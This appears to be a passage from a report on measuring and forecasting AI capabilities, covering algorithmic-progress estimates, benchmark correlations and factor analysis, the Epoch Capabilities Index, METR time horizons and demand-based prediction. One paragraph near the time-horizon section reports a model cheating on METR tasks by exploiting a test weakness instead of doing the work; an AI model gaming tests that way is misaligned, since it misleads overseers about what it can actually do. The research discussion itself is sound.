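| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About threefold | 2012–2023 | Success at predicting text |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | About sixfold (range 1 to 50) | 2023–2025 | Capability estimated from many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2023–2025 | Models that needed the least compute for their capability |

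A 2.1-fold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed to about a quarter after two years, and a 60-fold yearly gain would reduce it to 1/3,600.

Some of the difference comes from what the teams counted. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covered only pretraining, while MIRI also included *post-training*, the training that follows it. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training. The teams also chose different models. MIRI fitted its trend line to the most efficient ones, which may include models distilled from larger ones or tuned to the benchmarks.

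The estimates also depend on the performance level chosen. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a more direct method, grouping models of similar capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed fell within each group. The yearly gain ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains one reason for such differences, using research on image recognition. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter less, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to explain almost all the progress.

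Methods are also hard to separate from compute, because both have improved together. The regression separates them using k, which measures how much capability rises with extra compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute raised capability less than in the other two families. Using only that family's k, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a 20-fold yearly gain from methods, compared with fourfold using Llama 2's. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because a smaller k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to methods.

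Differences between laboratories also confound this estimate. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill objected that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If better laboratories also tend to use more compute, the regression may attribute the effect of their skill to the wrong factor. Whitfill argued that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated. The Epoch AI article's author, who worked on the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". His own guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

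Gundlach and colleagues found that a method's benefit can also depend on how much compute the developer uses. When they compared the transformer with the older LSTM, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target in text prediction and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other changes they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

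Their results, extrapolated to 2023, imply a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a small laboratory that adopts them should expect a much smaller gain.

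This extrapolation is very long. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, and the calculation for 2023 assumes about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Better hyperparameters for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, as they did in earlier re-runs of published comparisons.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether an estimate shows any yearly progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The advantage of these transformers over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers use more compute, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

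These methods are hard to apply to the leading models of 2026. Their developers mostly do not publish training compute, and little is publicly known about how much compute goes into post-training. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering. Outsiders therefore can't yet use such a regression to estimate how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead on the ARC-AGI games came from compute and how much from OpenAI's methods.

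## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

If models that do well in programming have usually done well in science too, a high programming score is a reason to expect a high science score, even if people don't know how the developer built the model. This pattern is the strongest case for extrapolating between tasks, and if it held without exception, one score could replace dozens of tests.

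### Correlation and the general factor

Suppose 50 models take a programming test and a science test. Each model's score on each test differs from the mean for that test by some amount, positive or negative. The *covariance* of the scores is the average product of these two differences. The *correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if models that score higher in programming tend to score neither higher nor lower in science, and negative if they tend to score lower. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models on each test.

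Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated rank correlations among about 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It also compared pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, with pairs from different categories. One group had a median of 0.68 and the other 0.79, but Epoch AI is inconsistent about which is which. The gap is small either way, so a mathematics score predicted programming scores nearly as well as it predicted scores on other mathematics tests, or even better.

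With *factor analysis*, researchers look for a few hidden variables that could produce such correlations. In the simplest version, a model's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

This is essentially the formula psychologists use for single test items. Here f is the hidden factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, and eᵢ is whatever affects that test alone. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor then explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the first test. A factor with substantial loadings on all the tests is a *general factor*, like Spearman's factor of general intelligence.

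*Principal component analysis*, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It has no separate term for errors specific to one test, such as those caused by an awkward answer format, so those errors end up in the weighted sums.

### Early studies of language models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, reviews three earlier attempts to find such dimensions in language models' scores.

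| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 tasks | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variation the tests shared |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | Tasks from a public leaderboard | A general factor with 65.6% of the variation |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 benchmarks | A first component with about 80% of the variation, and 96.7% for the first three together |

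Burnell and colleagues called their factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their data covered fewer models than tasks, and their factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept.

Ilić and Gignac started from CHC, the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends to benchmark designers. They assigned the tests to abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get the resulting model to fit the scores acceptably. A simpler model with two factors did fit. One factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and the other, which they named "artificial general ability", affected every test. This is evidence that the divisions between human abilities don't carry over neatly to language models.

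Ruan and colleagues' *observational scaling laws* use a model's first few principal components, instead of its training compute, to predict how it will do on another task.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test. In practice, developers stop using old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, and old models rarely take new ones. Item response theory, one of the four theories that Jo and Wilson compared, can deal with such gaps because it estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. A common version also allows for guessing:

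p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and c is the chance of guessing correctly. As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how strongly success depends on ability. For a question with four options, c = 0.25. If a = 1 and b = 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 80%. For a model with an ability of 0, it is about 45%.

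In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of one of the estimates of how quickly methods improve, Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it were a single item:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope of the benchmark's curve. The function σ now gives a score instead of a probability. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

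An invented example shows how the method compares models that haven't taken the same test. In this example, every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 1. A second model scores 88% on it, for a capability of 2, and 27% on a hard benchmark, whose difficulty must therefore be 3. A new model that has taken only the hard benchmark scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 4. The equation predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 12% on the hard one. In real data, many models have taken more than one benchmark, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

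Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

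The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a more convenient scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. The method estimates all the values together, so a model's value can change when results for other models are added. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very good in its own field, and that models tuned for benchmarks may get values that are too high.

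### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully represent what a model can do. To see how much it misses, they compared the scores their equation predicted with the actual ones. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted the equation to the same scores, so these figures measure how well one number summarises known results rather than how well it forecasts new ones.

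The remaining errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more work into programming and Google more into images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine the remaining variation more systematically. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all of its main weights were positive and similar in size. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom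 five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The analysis filled in missing scores using scores from the most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than complete results would.

Two very different situations would produce a large first component. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability affects all the tasks, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on each. A gain in programming would then give no reason to expect a gain in an area the developer had ignored.

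Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The training experiments described earlier are more direct evidence, because the researchers chose what each model was trained on. Those experiments support a position between the two worlds, since training on one domain improved performance in some others but not all.

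Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers have not prepared them for, and checking whether scores rise with general capability. The interactive ARC-AGI games were probably close to such a test when they first appeared, but the best models scored so near zero that the results could hardly show whether more capable models did better.

### Size as a common cause

Scores could also rise together because larger models are better at most things. Suppose a model's programming skill is P = S + u and its translation skill is T = S + v. S is the effect of the model's size, with a variance of 4 across models, and u and v are independent noise, each with a variance of 1. In this example, programming skill has no effect on translation skill.

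P and T share only S, so their covariance is 4. Each has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 4 / √(5 × 5), or 0.8. Among models of the same size, S doesn't vary, so the covariance and correlation are both zero.

A company comparing a very small model with a very large one could still use programming scores to guess which translates better, but they wouldn't help it choose the better translator from two models of the same size. A developer who raised a model's programming score by training it on more code, without making it larger, should also expect no gain in translation.

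A large share of explained variation doesn't rule this out. For seven skills built in the same way, the first principal component would explain (1 + 6 × 0.8) / 7, or 83%, of the variation, close to the figure of about 80% that Ruan and colleagues found with seven benchmarks.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, because both training compute and release date affect most scores. Its data on one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test. If a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, their ranking could differ more from their ranking on other tests.

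### Separating size from capability

Kearns tried to measure how much of the tendency for scores to rise together comes from model size. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score expected from each model's number of parameters.

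In the invented example with programming and translation, the correlation would have fallen to zero, but the real scores still have something in common apart from parameter count. This need not be a general ability. Developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text, which could affect every score. Skill at multiple-choice questions could do the same, because all 19 tasks use that format. The leaderboard also contains many modified versions of the same base models, so the 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models to 591 partly to remove such near-copies.

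Kearns's *structured capabilities model* adds size to factor analysis. First, he corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. He then assumed, in slightly simplified notation, that

f_k = w_k log n + u_k

x_i = Σ_k L_ik f_k + e_i

In the first line, a model's capability k depends partly on its number of parameters, n, and partly on other factors, u_k, so two models of the same size can have different capabilities. In the second line, the converted score on task i is a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error for that task. The error term keeps one badly worded task from distorting the estimates of all the capabilities.

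An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first affected tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and the second affected tasks such as recognising sarcasm and judging causes. The third affected multi-step tasks and appeared mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work was mainly a stand-in for model size.

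His results support this less clearly than he suggests. When he converted the scores to log-odds but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. This suggests that the conversion, rather than the information about size, broke up the dominant factor. All three factors also still rose with size. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parameter count explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

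Kearns also compared the methods' predictions. He set aside one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He worked out how scores on the set-aside task depended on those capabilities, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the converted scores, so lower numbers are better.

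| Method | Lowest-scoring 80% of models | Top 20% of models, not used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws (principal components) | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Scores on other tasks were much more useful than model size alone, which is good evidence that some extrapolation between tasks of this kind is possible. Kearns's model had smaller errors than the observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its advantage came from a single task, which asks when during a day a person could have gone somewhere. On the other 18 tasks, the average error was 0.89 for Kearns's model and 0.99 for the scaling laws. The method also needs weaker models' results on the new task, so it can't predict scores on a task that no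 model has been tested on.

### Order and distance

People also want to know how far apart models are and whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most benchmark scores can rank models loosely but can't measure how far apart they are. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 advanced mathematics problems, the model has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Combining benchmarks probably doesn't remove the difficulty, according to the essay,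 because people tend to build similar ones. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

The difficulty also appears in the equation behind the index. With a slope of 1, the expected score σ(C − D) equals

S / (S + T), where S = e^C and T = e^D

Both formulas give the same prediction for every model and benchmark. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are equally far apart, but on the second scale their values are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is almost three times as large as the first. Steady progress on the first scale is therefore accelerating progress on the second, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

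The same problem appears in real measurements of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. At that rate, if a model scoring 130 has a time horizon of 20 minutes, the same five-point gain adds 20 minutes when starting from 130 and 160 minutes when starting from 145.

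One reply is that distances on the first scale do have a meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, whatever the starting point. But the scale then measures success on benchmark questions, and a user may care more about working hours saved or money earned. The objection is strong against claims about the speed of progress but much weaker against using the index for extrapolation, because both scales give the same prediction of a model's score on another benchmark.

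### From many models to a single one

A factor describes how models differ, and a single model may not contain anything that corresponds to it. In the programming and translation example, scores were highly correlated because the models differed in size, but separate mechanisms could produce the two skills inside each model. If all the models were identical, there would be no differences for a factor to explain, even though each model could still program and translate.

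Predicting a new model's scores doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind them, as long as the model resembles the ones in the data. A doctor can likewise predict a child's height from the parents' heights without identifying a single gene. But developers change their methods quickly, and Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the available models are not a stable or representative population. He also says his results do not show that the capabilities he found cause the scores. To test that, he suggests changing the parts of a network that seem to produce a capability and checking whether the scores change.

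Voudouris and colleagues object that item response theory and similar methods also summarise patterns of success without identifying what makes items hard. If models have as much trouble with an arithmetic problem that has very long numbers as with one that contains an irrelevant remark, these methods give both problems the same difficulty rating. A developer could not tell from that rating whether to improve a model's calculation or its ability to ignore distractions.

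This also limits what the method can predict. A company with a new kind of invoice can't look up its difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, because Epoch AI calculates difficulty from models' results. The company could estimate the difficulty by testing a few models on the invoices, but then it would already have direct evidence of how those models perform. The estimate could also be poor if most of the models failed. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

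An alternative is to describe what each item requires. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates items on 18 dimensions of demand and profiles each model on the same dimensions. A company could rate its invoices in the same way and compare them with a model's profile before running a test. This would help only if the 18 dimensions include whatever makes the invoices hard for that model.

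## How well existing methods predict success on new tasks

Before a company lets a model check its invoices, it wants a forecast of how many the model will get right, and preferably which ones. Researchers test a forecasting method by hiding some results, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with the hidden results. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence for the method if the hidden cases were unlike those used to build it. Predicting results on more items from a familiar benchmark is easiest. Predicting them on an unfamiliar benchmark is harder, and predicting them on a company's own work is harder still.

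Researchers can also test a prediction method by withholding one model's results instead of one task's. A method that predicts how next year's model will do on programming problems may still not help predict how well that model will process invoices.

### What people expect

In many companies, people guess whether a model will succeed at a new task. For example, a manager might see a model summarise one meeting well and conclude that it can also answer customers' emails. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make such guesses.

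Each respondent saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and gave a new estimate for the first question. The change between the two estimates is the effect of seeing that answer. Respondents did not know which model they were judging. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

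For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer didn't change people's minds. So the team trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change them, and used it to choose most of the later questions. After eight rounds they had 18,972 examples. People's reactions were regular enough that BERT could predict them from the text of the questions, and it did this better than larger and newer models.

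The usual evaluation averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues average over the questions that people would choose for that particular model:

performance in use = Σ_x h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of model f's use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer f(x) is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model can therefore do badly in use because people give it questions it is bad at answering.

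In one example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. There are 100 questions of each type. People correctly judge that A can only do arithmetic, so they give it only those questions and it gets all 100 right. They assume that B can do all mathematics, so they give it all 300 questions and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. B is more useful if mistakes carry no penalty. But if each mistake cancels out two correct answers, B's net score is zero and A is the better choice, even though B can answer every question that A can.

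The same pattern appeared in real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when mistakes had serious ones, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing very little of them. In those cases, GPT-4 could do worse than less capable models on the questions people would choose for it.

This conclusion rests on predicted choices. The team combined a statistical model of people's beliefs with the language models' answers, and did not watch anyone use the models at work. Someone who has used one model for months has also seen far more than one of its answers, but that experience may be out of date as soon as the company switches to a new model.

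### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 18 dimensions of demand mentioned earlier, replaces people's impressions of similarity with ratings on those dimensions. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern knowledge of different subjects, and two concern other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual an item is and how much work it contains. For example, a question with ten easy additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it requires no better understanding of arithmetic.

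A language model rates each item on every scale from 0 to 5 or more, following written descriptions and examples of each level. For example, one item could be a story in which Sally's marble is moved from a basket to a box while she is away, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. The model may rate this item 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The team rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then ran 15 language models on them. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they plotted its success rate against the logical demand of the items. At each level they used only items whose other demands were no higher, so that a failure was less likely to have another cause. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's profile.

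A profile can explain a failure. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale where the item demands 4, the shortfall on that scale is the likely cause. To make the forecasts, the team trained a separate statistical program for each language model. Each program estimated the model's chance of success on an item from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

They then hid some of the results. The table shows the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to an item a model had solved than to one it had failed, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would a benchmark average, because it gives every item the same chance.

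| What the team hid | Prediction from demand ratings | Prediction by a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Some items from each task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower |

The ratings were no better than the other method on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy as the distance grew. This is good evidence that they capture something common to different benchmarks. Even so, the program put about one pair in four in the wrong order on an unfamiliar benchmark.

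It was better at predicting how many items a model would solve than which ones. When it gave a group of items a 70% chance of being solved, the model solved close to 70% of them. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks. If the predictions were as accurate for invoices as for an unfamiliar benchmark, a company could estimate the number of errors fairly well, but it would still have to check the invoices to find them.

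Predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks lost the most accuracy for models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Prediction scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The leading models of 2026 also reason this way, so their results may be harder to predict too. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to gaps in their data, because the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and few items were too hard for the best models. They expect a broader collection to restore the accuracy, but this is a hypothesis. All the benchmarks also consisted of written questions with answers that a program could mark, so even the least familiar ones were very different from a day's work in an accounts department.

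A model can also fail at something it is able to do because it has an unhelpful tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the method to such *propensities*. More ability never hurts, but both too much and too little caution can. Apart from a scaling factor, they write the probability of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

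Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits between which it does no harm, a is how sharply success drops outside those limits, and σ turns a number into a probability, as before. Suppose a model tends to choose red things over blue ones and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight tendency leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong tendency does, so the upper limit is higher.

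Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. But they had pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, and had written easy questions so that lack of ability would not hide the effect. Differences in caution between two commercial models may be much smaller and add less to a forecast.

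### Matching profiles to jobs

A company that wants to apply a capability profile to invoices needs a description of the job in the same terms. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such descriptions for several kinds of work in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They rated how much each of about 19,500 benchmark items demands memory, planning, language and other capabilities, and estimated the profiles of six Google and OpenAI models. They also asked employees in six kinds of work to choose their five most important work activities. For each activity, the employees picked five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The team kept the answers of 410 people.

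A model's suitability S for an activity is a weighted average of its capabilities on a logarithmic scale:

log S = Σ_k w_k log θ_k

Here θ_k is the model's level of capability k, and w_k is the share of points that employees gave that capability. If employees split their points for an activity equally between language and planning, a model with levels of 16 in language and 4 in planning has a suitability of √(16 × 4), or 8.

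The team checked the first half of this procedure on 20 simulated systems whose profiles they had chosen. They simulated each system's answers to the benchmark and estimated its profile from those answers. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across capabilities. When they compared two simulated systems for the same activity, they identified the more suitable one about 90% of the time.

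This test shows that the calculations work if their assumptions are true. Prunty and colleagues used the same equations to produce the answers and to analyse them, so the test could not detect a mistake in the equations. They acknowledge this and leave the comparison with performance on real tasks to future work. They also found that staff at the participating companies and people recruited online gave very similar weights to the same activities. This suggests the two groups agree about what the work requires, but they could share the same misconceptions.

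The suitability score also doesn't measure the chance of success. Employees rated how important each capability is, but an important capability doesn't always need to be strong. Language is the most important capability for both writing a birthday card and drafting a treaty, though the treaty takes more skill. The ratings also describe what the work requires of people, and a model might do it differently.

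In practice, the scores gave little information specific to any one activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, because employees gave most weight to much the same capabilities for each. A company choosing among these six models would have learned almost as much from a general ranking. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which uses to try out first, and their evidence doesn't support relying on them for more than that.

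### Time horizons

METR predicts success from a single feature of a task, the time a skilled person needs to do it. Most of its tasks involve software, such as fixing a program or training a small machine-learning model. METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time if nobody has done so. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ T))

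T is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how quickly the probability of success falls each time T doubles. H is the time horizon, the value of T at which that probability is 50%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. A probability of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 4 hours 49 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27 minutes, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or 0.41. Each doubling of the working time therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. Of the results in the table, METR reported those for 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, and the others follow from the curve.

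| Human working time | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With a horizon of almost five hours, the model fails half the time on tasks of that length and one time in five on tasks of less than half an hour, so it cannot be trusted with five hours of work. The curve implies that it would also succeed on about a third of 16-hour tasks of the same sort. These percentages are averages over METR's mixture of tasks, so the model may nearly always complete one 16-hour task and never complete another.

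The curve is least reliable at the long end, where METR has few tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR's March correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

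Even the larger task set is now too easy for newer models. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not measure longer horizons reliably. If a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work. Different ways of scoring these attempts gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust. For someone who wants the work done, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, but the right score may be less clear to someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, because a model that cheats has not shown whether it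 could have succeeded honestly.

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on the screen tasks. The horizons had been growing at similar rates, so the growth rate carried over between these kinds of work much better than the horizon itself did.

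Forecasts of time horizons depend on which part of the trend people extend. METR's January figures give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Horizons would grow 3.6 times in a year at the first rate and about 17 times at the second. A company that wants to use AI to process invoices can't determine from either rate whether that work resembles METR's tasks.

### Forecasts from training scale

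Developers would like to know what a model will do before they pay to train it. They can predict quite accurately how well it will guess the next token on average, because this improves smoothly with compute. Using that prediction to work out the model's score on a particular task is harder.

According to its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI successfully predicted how well the model would do on most of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report also describes a task on which earlier models had done worse the larger they were, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

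Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, forecast language models' scores on many tasks. When he extrapolated to ten times the compute, his predictions of the average score on a collection of difficult tasks were off by about six percentage points, while his predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a developer may forecast a model's overall score well and still be badly wrong about the one task a customer needs.

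*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as models get better at predicting text. Scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. In others they fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure how well models predict, could completely change the trend.

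The other 61% weren't necessarily pure chance, because a score can rise unevenly and still be higher for most larger models. But a developer who sees a straight line for small models can't assume that it will continue, or that another laboratory would find the same line. All these forecasts also predict a larger model's score from smaller models' results on the same task, so they can't be made for a task without such results.

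### Do commonsense benchmarks predict commonsense tasks?

Calling a benchmark a test of common sense implies that models that score well on it should do well on other tasks that require common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this for four well-known tests, using 23 open models from six families. They also used revised versions of the four tests, in which other researchers had removed or reworded faulty items. The eight new tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking what a character in a story wrongly believes.

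Models that did well on the commonsense tests usually did well on two of the new tasks, one about false beliefs and one, TRIP, that requires following physical changes through a sequence of events. The evidence was weaker for sarcasm. The other tasks showed no reliable positive relationship with the commonsense tests, and on one of them, understanding what a speaker implies, some of the correlations were negative. On average, a model's rank on a new task differed by six places from its rank on a commonsense test, which is a lot among 23 models.

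Broad capability could explain even the successful predictions, since a better model tends to do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for model size, model family and scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science. None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant. But with so few models and so many adjustments, only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

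Their second test was closer to practical forecasting. They fitted an equation to five model families, used it to predict the sixth, and repeated this for every family. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than predicting the average for every model, and a negative value is worse than that.

| New task | Size and the three other tests | With commonsense scores added |
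|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The commonsense scores clearly helped here. They helped less with one other task, recognising what a sentence takes for granted, and not at all with sarcasm. But the gains are large partly because predictions made without the commonsense scores were poor. Many of the smaller models probably did little better than guessing on the graduate-level science questions, so the three tests may have been a weak measure of broad capability. With a better measure, adding the commonsense scores might have improved the predictions less.

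Two further results are evidence against assuming that a benchmark measures what its name says. The revised tests had cleaner items than the originals but predicted success on the new tasks no better. Tests of social reasoning were also not consistently better at predicting success on social tasks, nor were tests of physical reasoning at predicting success on physical ones. Across all test-task pairs, correlations were weaker when the test and task came from the same area than when they came from different areas. Some of the new tasks had very few items, only 31 in one case, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier and had at most 72 billion parameters.

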